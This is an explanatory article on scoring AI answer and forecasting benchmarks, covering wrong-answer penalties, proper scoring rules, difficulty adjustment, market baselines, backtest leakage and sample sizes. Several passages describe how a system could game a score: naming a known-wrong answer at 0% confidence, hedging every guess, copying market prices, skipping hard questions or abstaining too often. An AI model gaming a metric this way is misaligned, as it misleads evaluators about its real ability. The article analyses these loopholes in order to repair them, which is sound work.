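The best-known benchmark with a built-in penalty for wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It covers business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's score on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

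Claude Fable 5.2 is also the most accurate model, at 79%. Its net score of 67 means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%.

Hallucination rate alone is a poor way to rank models, because a program that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%. On Artificial Analysis's page, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third at 8%. An earlier version of the page listed a model with about a billion parameters first, at 1%. Small models can be good at identifying questions they can't answer, but they can also get low rates by declining nearly everything.

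First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on unpublished problems that mathematicians have already solved. Its third batch, in October 2026, introduced negative scoring so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit a wrong proof. About thirty expert reviewers graded five systems on ten problems, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Average marks ranged from above 0.6 to −0.6 or below.

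Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted no solution for some problems. Humanize, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, submitted solutions that all contained major errors. The announcement leads with the number of problems solved, which was nine out of ten for the best system, ProofCouncil, and none for Humanize. That count treats a missing solution and a wrong proof alike, although a mathematician has to spend hours checking a wrong proof. A benchmark with a good penalty can still rank systems by accuracy in its headline.

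### The trap in scoring one answer and a confidence

A single target suits one kind of user. An evaluator who wants a score that suits every user can ask for an answer with a confidence *c* and score the two together, but this is easy to get wrong.

Forecasts in *WorldReasoner* consist of a chosen answer and a confidence, *c*. For the 46 multiple-choice questions among the benchmark's 345, the penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the chosen answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. This looks like the Brier score and rewards an honest confidence for a fixed answer, but the system also chooses the answer.

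Suppose five candidates are competing to run a central bank. The favourite has a 40% chance and the least likely has a 2% chance. A system that picks the favourite and honestly reports 40% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. One that picks the least likely candidate and honestly reports 2% has an expected penalty of about 0.02. A system that names someone who isn't a candidate and reports 0% gets a penalty of exactly 0, which is the best possible score even though the answer is useless.

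The expected penalty for an honest confidence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the system is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong. A system can always be certain of being wrong by choosing an answer it knows is wrong. *WorldReasoner*'s log score has the same flaw, because it scores a wrong answer using 1 − *c*, where *c* is the stated confidence.

The benchmark paper describes the formula as a reduced version of the multiple-choice Brier score, adopted because the benchmark's software records one answer and not a probability for every option. The harm from gaming is probably small, because accuracy is the headline measure and a system that named absurd answers would do very badly on it. But the formula can mislead even without gaming, because it favours an honest system that picks unlikely answers over an honest one that picks the most likely answer.

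The repair is to score 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, with higher scores better. A system with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p*(2*c* − *c*²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*².

This is greatest when *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Reporting your honest confidence is still best, and now choosing the most likely answer is too. In the central bank example, the favourite is worth 0.16, the outsider 0.0004 and the absurd answer 0.

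Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, use this rule, including in training, for questions such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The usual multiple-choice Brier score isn't available for these questions because nobody can list every possible answer in advance. When the options can be listed, asking for a probability for each is better, since it shows how the system ranks the candidates besides its top choice.

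The repaired score is twice a system's average score over all confidence targets from 0 to 1. Suppose a system reports confidence *c* and answers only when *c* exceeds the target *t*. With the rescaled points, a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*. Adding these up over targets from 0 to *c* gives *c* − *c*²/2 for a right answer and −*c*²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the repaired score in each case. An evaluator who doesn't know which target users need can therefore use the repaired score to average over all of them. A confidence of 0 always scores 0, so it works as an abstention.

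### Hedging in words

Assistants rarely state their confidence as a number. They say "probably", "I believe" or "it may be", or give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of a date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover these answers, and that attaching a confidence number to every statement would make conversation very odd.

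If "it may be X" earns the full point when X is right and no penalty when X is wrong, a system could put "may" in front of every guess, and the test would again measure only accuracy. Halving both the point and the penalty doesn't help much. With a 75% confidence target, a hedged answer would earn 0.5 when right and lose 1.5 when wrong. It would beat abstaining only when the system is more than 75% confident, and at that level a plain answer would earn twice as much on average, so hedging would never be the best choice.

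The repaired score solves this if the grader assigns a confidence to each phrasing. For example, "I don't know" could count as 0%, "I think it's X" as 50% and "It's X" as 100%.

| Wording | If right | If wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 25% |
| "I think it's X" | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% to 75% |
| "It's X" | 1 | −1 | above 75% |

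The hedged answer scores a quarter of a point lower than the unhedged one when it is right and three quarters of a point higher when it is wrong. A system that maximizes its expected score under this rule will use each phrase for a different range of confidence, as a listener would want.

Finer distinctions need a scale that links words to numbers, and published scales differ. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%. "May" is even harder to score, because it applies to anything with a probability above zero, so no outcome can prove it wrong.

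An evaluator can measure how often an assistant is right when it says "definitely", "probably" or "might", instead of deciding in advance that these words mean 95%, 75% and 40%.

| Phrase | Answers | Right | Observed share | Planned reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Definitely" | 100 | 80 | 80% | 95% |
| "Probably" | 60 | 45 | 75% | 75% |
| "Might" | 40 | 28 | 70% | 40% |

The Brier score for whether the answers are right is 0.208 when each confidence word is read as its planned probability, and 0.178 when it is read as the share of answers with that word that were right. Giving all 200 answers the same probability, 76.5%, would score 0.180, which is almost as good. Better probabilities for the words would correct the calibration, but the user would still learn almost nothing about which answers are right from this assistant's choice of words.

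How the reader interprets a hedge matters as much as what the assistant meant by it. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a lease allows subletting and writes that it is "likely". A tenant who would sublet only if the chance were above 75% should check with a lawyer first. The tenant will do that if they take "likely" to mean 60%, but will sublet without checking if they take it to mean 85%.

To test whether an assistant's wording loses information, an evaluator can show its answers to a sample of readers, ask each reader how likely they think the outcome is, and score the readers' numbers. If those numbers score much worse than the probabilities the assistant gives when asked directly, the wording is losing information. This costs more than grading the text alone, but it measures the belief that people will act on.

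### Do penalties make systems refuse too often?

A heavy penalty for wrong answers might encourage an assistant to decline whenever it has a doubt, which would make it safe but useless. Setting a confidence target partly addresses this problem, because the penalty encourages refusal only when the system's confidence is below the target. With a 75% target, a system that is 90% confident expects 0.6 points from answering and none from abstaining, so refusing unnecessarily lowers its expected score.

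Evidence from late 2025 also suggests that models abstain too rarely. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

At those penalties, however, a program that always says "I don't know" would have scored highest, much as a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have beaten Finley on accuracy. No single confidence threshold suits every use, because a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, so a test that always states one differs from ordinary use.

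A risk-coverage curve plots a system's error rate against its coverage, the share of questions it answers, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one target. To draw it, the evaluator has the system answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to all of them.

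Suppose systems H and J each get 68 of 100 questions right. H is 95% confident on 40 questions and gets 38 of them right, 70% confident on 30 and gets 21 right, and 30% confident on the other 30 and gets 9 right. J is 68% confident on every question.

| Coverage | H: wrong among answered | J: wrong among answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 5% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% | 32% |
| 100% | 32% | 32% |

Accuracy shows only the bottom row. For a user with a 75% target, H should answer the 40 questions it is most confident about, which earns 38 − 3 × 2 = 32 points, and J should answer none.

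The curve also shows how many points a system loses by withholding too many answers. For a user with a 50% target, H scores 59 − 11 = 48 points by answering 70 questions, but only 36 if it stops at 40. The developer or the user can fix this by lowering the cut-off, without changing the model. If a system's curve is nearly flat, like J's, no cut-off will help. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so the user also needs a calibration check to know where to stop.

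When a system won't give a confidence, an evaluator can get a few points on the curve by changing the instructions. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing right and wrong answers across several stated targets. They also tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* imply the following approximate figures:

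| Model | Wrong when told to answer everything | Left to itself: answered / wrong among answered | With the consistency check: answered / wrong among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 99% / 28% | 70% / 13% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 93% / 47% | 56% / 25% |
| Grok 4 | 51% | 96% / 49% | 51% / 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 67% / 45% | 54% / 37% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy on the ordinary test. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

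Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 was by far the most willing to abstain, but it still got 45% of its answers wrong, close to GPT-5's 47%. With the check, the two models answered about the same share of questions, and GPT-5 made a third fewer errors than Claude. Abstaining is only useful if a system does it on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

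## Comparing systems on easy and hard questions

When a system abstains on the questions it would get wrong, the remaining questions are easier, so its average score improves although its forecasts have not. Forecasting benchmarks have the same problem even when nobody abstains, because they ask different questions at different times. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3, which was better than the 0.149 an earlier study had found for a human crowd and worse than a 0.121 from the ForecastBench paper. But the three scores come from different sets of questions, and the paper warns that they are not directly comparable.

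### How the weaker system gets the better score

Always forecasting the base rate *b* gives an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), so the choice of questions alone can move the score from 0.25 when *b* is 50% to 0.0475 when *b* is 5%.

Suppose system K has some skill and system L knows only base rates. K is better on both kinds of question:

| | Even-odds questions | Questions with a 5% base rate | Mix it answered | Raw Brier score |
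| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 0.200 | 0.040 | 80 even-odds, 20 rare | 0.168 |
| L | 0.250 | 0.0475 | 20 even-odds, 80 rare | 0.088 |

L's raw score is about half of K's, although K would beat L on any set of questions that both answered. L might have picked the easy questions, or the organisers might have assigned them to L.

The same question also gets easier as its resolution date approaches, so a system that forecasts a match the night before will look better than an equally good one that forecast it a week earlier. Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores on Prophet Arena generally improved as events drew near, for both the models and the market. They warn against comparing raw scores across lead times, and they drop every forecast made within three hours of resolution.

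### Skill against a base-rate forecaster

The oldest correction is the skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference that has no special knowledge:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

A reference forecast that uses the base rate for each kind of question would score 0.2095 on K's mix and 0.088 on L's. K's skill score is therefore 20% and L's is zero, so K correctly ranks above L.

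Li and colleagues compared language models with a base-rate forecaster on their 3,000 Polymarket questions. This tests whether a model adds any information. They also compared the models in pairs, using only the questions both models answered, which shows whether a different model would have done better on the same questions.

Using a skill score assumes that the reference forecast reflects how easy each question is. If the evaluator instead uses one overall base rate for each set, the reference forecast is 14% for every question in L's set, which scores 0.120, and 41% for every question in K's set, which scores 0.242. L's skill score then rises to 27%, close to K's 31%, just because L can distinguish questions about rare events from questions with roughly even odds. Many real questions have no obvious base rate, so the evaluator has to choose one, and that choice affects the skill score.

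A system can still raise its score by skipping questions. If it beats the reference by 20% on sports and only matches it on economics, it can score 20% by answering only the sports questions.

### Estimating how hard each question is

When ForecastBench began in 2024, it avoided the problem by giving every model the same 1,000 questions. If a model skipped a question, the organisers entered a forecast of 50%, or the crowd's forecast if the question came from a prediction market. Karger and colleagues conceded that some might find the second rule overly generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. The crowd usually forecast better than the models did, so the rule considerably favoured models that skipped market questions.

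This design works for one round. It breaks down when a model released in 2026 has to be ranked against one whose questions date from 2024. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Adjusting scores for question difficulty reduces the penalty for a bad score on a hard question and the credit for a good score on an easy one. ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of a market question as the squared error of the market's price. Questions generated from databases have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general level, the question's difficulty and chance. The model estimates all the levels and difficulties together.

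The second method can link forecasters who never answered the same question. Suppose an older model answered both of these sets:

| | 2024 questions | 2025 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Newer model | | 0.07 |

The newer model scored 0.07 on the 2025 questions, and the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions. The older model did not change between the two sets but scored 0.05 better on the 2025 questions, which suggests that they were easier by that much. On the 2024 questions, the newer model would therefore have scored about 0.12, 0.02 worse than the superforecasters.

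The calculation assumes that the older model is equally good on both sets, relative to everyone else, but its knowledge may have been out of date by 2025. If a copy with up-to-date knowledge would have scored 0.06 on the 2025 questions, those questions were actually 0.08 easier than the other set, and the newer model's equivalent score is 0.15. Using an outdated model to link the sets therefore makes new questions look harder than they are, and the models that answer them look better than they are. ForecastBench limits this error by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, then the best model, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relied entirely on intermediate models.

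The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true order it knew. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. So the adjustment removes much of the distortion, at least in conditions like the simulated ones. It can't stop a system from answering only questions on topics it is good at, so a model must now also answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

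ForecastBench adds the average question difficulty back into its scores, so a forecaster's score can change even when their forecasts don't. The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, yet their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on the Brier Index (where higher is better) between April and August 2026. Dominus traced the drop to the average difficulty of the question pool, which had risen by 37%. Scores from the same day can be compared across forecasters, but April scores can't be compared with August scores, even for the same forecaster.

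Prophet Arena's software offers a more elaborate alternative, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) describes a model that estimates each system's ability, each event's difficulty, and how sharply each event distinguishes strong forecasters from weak ones. Events that distinguish them well get more weight. But the estimates need many events and many systems.

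### Scoring against the other forecasters

Metaculus avoids estimating difficulty by comparing forecasters who answered the same question. Its head-to-head score compares two forecasters, and its peer score averages a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question.

Suppose three forecasters gave an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happened. The first forecaster's peer score is the average of 100 × ln(0.8/0.6) and 100 × ln(0.8/0.4), which is 49. The others get 6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If the question had been harder and all three had given half those probabilities, every log score would be worse by 0.693, but the peer scores would be the same because the ratios between the forecasts would not change.

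Peer scores depend heavily on who else takes part. If the 40% forecaster drops out, the 60% forecaster's peer score falls from 6 to −29, even though the forecast is the same. A peer score of 10 among experts may reflect more skill than a score of 30 among beginners.

Because peer scores average zero, they also hide progress. If every bot in a tournament improved by the same factor, their peer scores would not change. To see a trend, Metaculus needs a head-to-head comparison with human professionals. According to Wilson, the score from that comparison went from −11.3 for the best bots in the third quarter of 2024 to −0.26 in summer 2026. Reading this as progress by the bots assumes that the professionals stayed about as good and that the newer questions were not relatively easier for either side.

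The effect of skipping questions depends on how a leaderboard combines peer scores. If it adds them up, a skipped question counts as zero, which is what an average forecaster gets, so a below-average forecaster gains by skipping. If it averages them over the questions answered, a specialist gains by forecasting only in areas where others know less. Metaculus uses the average for its Peer Accuracy leaderboard, partly to recognise people who research a few questions deeply. It also offers a baseline score, which compares each forecast with a flat prior that gives every outcome an equal chance. Metaculus admits that the flat prior is "pretty easy to beat", so a positive baseline score is weak evidence of skill.

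Scoring also needs to account for timing, because someone who joins a question on its last day has more news than someone who forecast at the start. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at one specified time, by default when the site reveals the community's forecast. Everyone is then scored at the same lead time, before seeing what the community predicted.

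### Scoring against the market

Prediction market prices provide a reference forecast for each question that also adapts to the lead time. A price of 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a forecast of about 80%. Prophet Arena scores this market forecast alongside the models as a "market baseline".

It also measures how much money a model's forecasts would make. The rule bets $1 on every contract, choosing the side with the higher ratio of the model's probability to the price. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance, a Yes contract costs 20 cents and a No contract costs 80 cents. The ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for Yes and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for No, so the rule buys five Yes contracts, which pay $5 in total if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The model's return is the average payout per dollar bet, and anything below $1 is a loss.

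Yang and colleagues published these results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

Every forecaster lost money, including GPT-5, which had a slightly better Brier score than the market. Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok 4 but a better return.

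The two columns can disagree because a bet at a correct price breaks even on average, whatever the bettor believes. If an event has a 50% chance and Yes costs 50 cents, a model that forecasts 90% gets back $1 per dollar on average, although its expected Brier score is a poor 0.41. Bad forecasts therefore don't lower returns where the market is right. Li imagines one model that is much better at sports, where markets are accurate, and another that is slightly better at finance, where they are not. The first has the better Brier score, but the second makes more money.

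Long shots distort returns further. If a model gives an event a 3% chance and the contract costs 2 cents, the $1 stake buys 50 contracts, which pay $50 if the event happens. Over 1,000 bets, that one win adds 5 cents to the average return, which is more than GPT-5's lead over the market. The rule also stakes $1 whether the model's forecast differs from the price by one point or by forty.

Real trading adds still more noise. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which six frontier models traded with real money for 57 days. All of them lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The paper argues that profit reflects timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill.

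Any comparison with a market also assumes that the market is about equally good on all questions. Yang and colleagues found that several leading models beat the market price when they forecast far in advance, but the market did better near resolution because it absorbed news faster. A model's standing against the market also depends on the topic, and 76% of the events behind the table were sports. Yang and colleagues report that the patterns held when they rebalanced the categories.

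### Copying the crowd

A forecaster that can see the market's price can get a good score by repeating it. ForecastBench gives models on its tournament leaderboard the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. At the time, it was the top model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

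Dominus measured how much models gain from seeing the market price. ForecastBench runs its own standard models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. The typical Brier Index score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so most of these models would have done better by copying it.

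People can also rely on the market price. The superforecasters had it, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Copying the market price is fine for a user who only wants a good number for an event with a busy market. But most decisions have no market, and a score achieved by copying doesn't measure how well the system would forecast without one. Withholding the price only partly solves the problem, because a system with web search can find it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure only a system's edge over the human crowd. An evaluator could then show every system the price, since repeating it would not improve a system's score.

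Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so higher is better and copying the market scores zero. Suppose the market says 60% and an agent says 80%. The agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. Its expected score is positive only if the true probability is above 70%, halfway between the two forecasts. The score is strictly proper because the agent can't influence the market's part of it. Their benchmark also makes agents lock in their forecasts before anyone can see them, so agents can't copy each other.

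Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score does not change their ranking when they all answer the same questions, because every score shifts by the same amount. *Beyond Brier*, a company preprint, makes this point and checks it on data. The resulting edge over the market matters when forecasters answer different questions, and for judging whether a forecaster adds anything beyond the market's forecast.

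Comparing forecasters with the market doesn't fully correct for difficulty either. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how uncertain the market was and found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, and worst where the market is nearly sure. The gap between these extremes was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. A set with many questions priced near 50% therefore makes the average forecaster look better. Strong forecasters showed a smaller gap, 0.013, and reweighting the superforecasters' questions hardly changed their result.

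ForecastBench scores market questions against the price on the day forecasts are due, but the price in the prompt is ten days old. The due-date price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older price had 0.084, so a system that copies the price in its prompt scores slightly below zero.

### Backtests that contain the answer

A backtest scores forecasts of past events, and any later information that reaches the system improves its score. Such information often gets in through a search engine, even one told to return only pages from before the question date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) graded the pages from such searches by how much they revealed about later events, then let a model forecast from them. With only pages that leaked nothing, the model's Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages at all and hardly better than always saying 50%. With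 pages that leaked strongly, the score improved to 0.108.

The leaked pages made a model with almost no skill on these questions look excellent. The improvement of 0.132 is nearly eight times the 0.017 gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in spring 2026.

Pages leak later information because websites update them without changing the date, or because a sidebar shows current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Deleting such pages helps but introduces another bias. If a publisher later corrected an article that originally got the story wrong, the filter removes it, so the system is not shown a misleading report that a live forecaster would have had to deal with.

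The model's training data is another route, since stated training cutoffs are unreliable. GPT-4o normally denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to that month, it gave the correct date. (It might have guessed, as the press had discussed the visit in October.)

Comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff can be misleading, because the later questions may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore corrects for difficulty with a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the crowd's forecast at the time.

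Scoring a system by its edge over the market doesn't protect against leakage. In a backtest, the market price dates from when traders didn't know the answer, so any accuracy the system gains from leaked information counts as edge.

### Where AI stands on ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses only questions about future events, so its results are free of this kind of leakage. Its figures below compare superforecasters with the best AI system at each date. Lower Brier scores and higher Brier Index values are better.

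| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions only | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions only | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Only the figures within a row are comparable. The superforecasters' score got worse between October 2025 and March 2026 although they made no new forecasts.

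The overall gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed faster than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026, and in March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues predicted March 2027 on the Brier score. On 16 July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. That figure is about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore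 consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

AI systems did best on the questions generated from databases, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Forecasters can do well on those questions by looking up figures and working out base rates. The institute gave more weight to market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system became the first to pass the superforecasters' median on those questions.

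A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they usually discuss and revise them. Teams have beaten individuals in controlled trials. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute had listed the age of the human data among its own caveats.

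Good Judgment also complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were copying prices. Dominus's analysis in August partly addresses this. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 on the Brier score and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, which pure copying could not have achieved. But when Dominus corrected for having tested 527 entries at once, no entry clearly beat the market. These two leads are therefore only suggestive, and the superforecasters' lead is based on 57 questions.

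A direct comparison would need both sides to answer the same questions on the same day. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which people and machines can both update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers have asked.

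## Telling skill from luck with few resolved questions

When two systems answer the same questions on the same day, neither has an easier set, but the better one can still score worse by chance. Forecaster A, who gave a hundred questions their true probabilities of 90% or 70%, had a better Brier score than forecaster B, who said 80% every time. That example fixed the outcomes to match the probabilities. If the outcomes are instead drawn at random from those probabilities, B beats A on about 8% of such sets and ties on another 4%.

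### Comparing two forecasters question by question

In a paired test, the evaluator scores both forecasters on each question and subtracts one score from the other. The average of these differences estimates the gap in skill, and their standard deviation measures how much they vary from question to question.

For A and B, only four differences are possible:

| A's forecast | Resolution | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | B minus A | Questions |
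| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 45 |
| 90% | No | 0.81 | 0.64 | −0.17 | 5 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 35 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 15 |

The average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.077. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gives a standard error of about 0.008. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average, so it runs from −0.005 to 0.025. This interval includes zero, so a hundred questions are too few to show that A is better.

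The bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume the average follows a bell curve. A program draws a hundred questions at random from the original hundred, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. It does this ten thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. For A and B, the two methods give nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is safer when a few large differences dominate the average, as they often do with the log score. But neither method can account for large errors that don't appear in the sample. If a bot gives 0.1% to events that really happen 2% of the time, there is a better than even chance that none of them will happen in thirty such questions, and the scores won't reveal the error.

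Scoring both forecasters on the same questions makes the test far more sensitive. Brier scores vary a lot between questions, mostly because some events surprise everybody, and subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's on each question removes much of that shared surprise. If A and B answered separate sets of equally hard questions, the evaluator would need about 8,400 questions for each of them to detect the gap as reliably as with 470 shared ones. Two forecasters with heavily overlapping intervals can still be clearly different, because each forecaster's own interval includes the surprises they have in common, so the evaluator needs the interval for the difference.

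### How many questions a gap needs

Evaluators usually choose a test that wrongly reports a difference between equal forecasters 5% of the time, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To get both, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 take it to the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 keep bad luck from pulling it back under the threshold more than one time in five. Rearranging gives

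questions needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation / gap)².

For A and B, the number of questions needed on the Brier score is 7.85 × (0.077 / 0.01)², or about 470. On the log score, the average gap is 0.032 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so about 450 questions are needed, and the choice of score hardly matters here.

Accuracy can never detect the gap, because A and B both favour Yes on every question and so would score the same even over a million questions. In general, accuracy can distinguish two forecasters only on questions where their forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%.

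Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart, which is a problem now that the leading systems are close together. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus of its own analyses and about 80 outside works, cites a live test in which the AIA Forecaster competed with market prices on 64 questions. The system's developers said that this was too few to separate the two. If the differences in that test varied as much as those between A and B, 64 questions could reliably reveal only a gap of 0.027 or more, which is wider than the gap between superforecasters and the best models on ForecastBench in March 2026.

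### Bots against professionals

The longest-running paired comparison of this kind is Metaculus's contest between a team of bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 the professionals received a random third of the bots' questions. They had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts or comments. For a Yes/No question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

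The organisers have to choose the bot team before anyone compares it with the professionals. In Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, which covers the third quarter of 2024, they tried different team sizes on questions that only the bots had answered, and a team of nine did best. The same method picked a single bot in the next quarter. Since early 2025 the team has been the ten bots with the highest total scores on the bot-only questions.

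| Season | Bots entered | Bot team | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | 55 | best nine | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | best one | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | best ten | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | best ten | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | best ten | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | best ten | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

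A negative score means the bots did worse. For scale, a forecaster who randomly says 42% or 58% on questions with even odds loses about 1.25 points per question to a perfect opponent, who always says 50%. One who randomly says 21% or 79% loses about 20 points per question.

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* covers the third season, when the professionals answered 100 of the 424 questions. But the four scores don't show whether the bots were catching up or falling further behind. Metaculus noted in 2025 that the true score could have been −15 throughout, and −15 lies inside all four intervals. The contest also got harder for the bots in 2025, when the organisers added multiple-choice and numeric questions. The professionals may have improved too, since they had been practising as a team.

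The bots' gain of 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck, since its standard error is about 4.7. An easier mix of questions can't explain it either, because the bots' score on Yes/No questions alone rose from −14.8 to −2.5.

The interval also shrank by more than half, although the number of shared questions rose only from 93 to 99. It shrank mainly because the standard deviation of the head-to-head score fell from about 42 points to 18. Two teams' scores on a question can differ widely only if their forecasts do, so the two teams were presumably giving much more similar forecasts.

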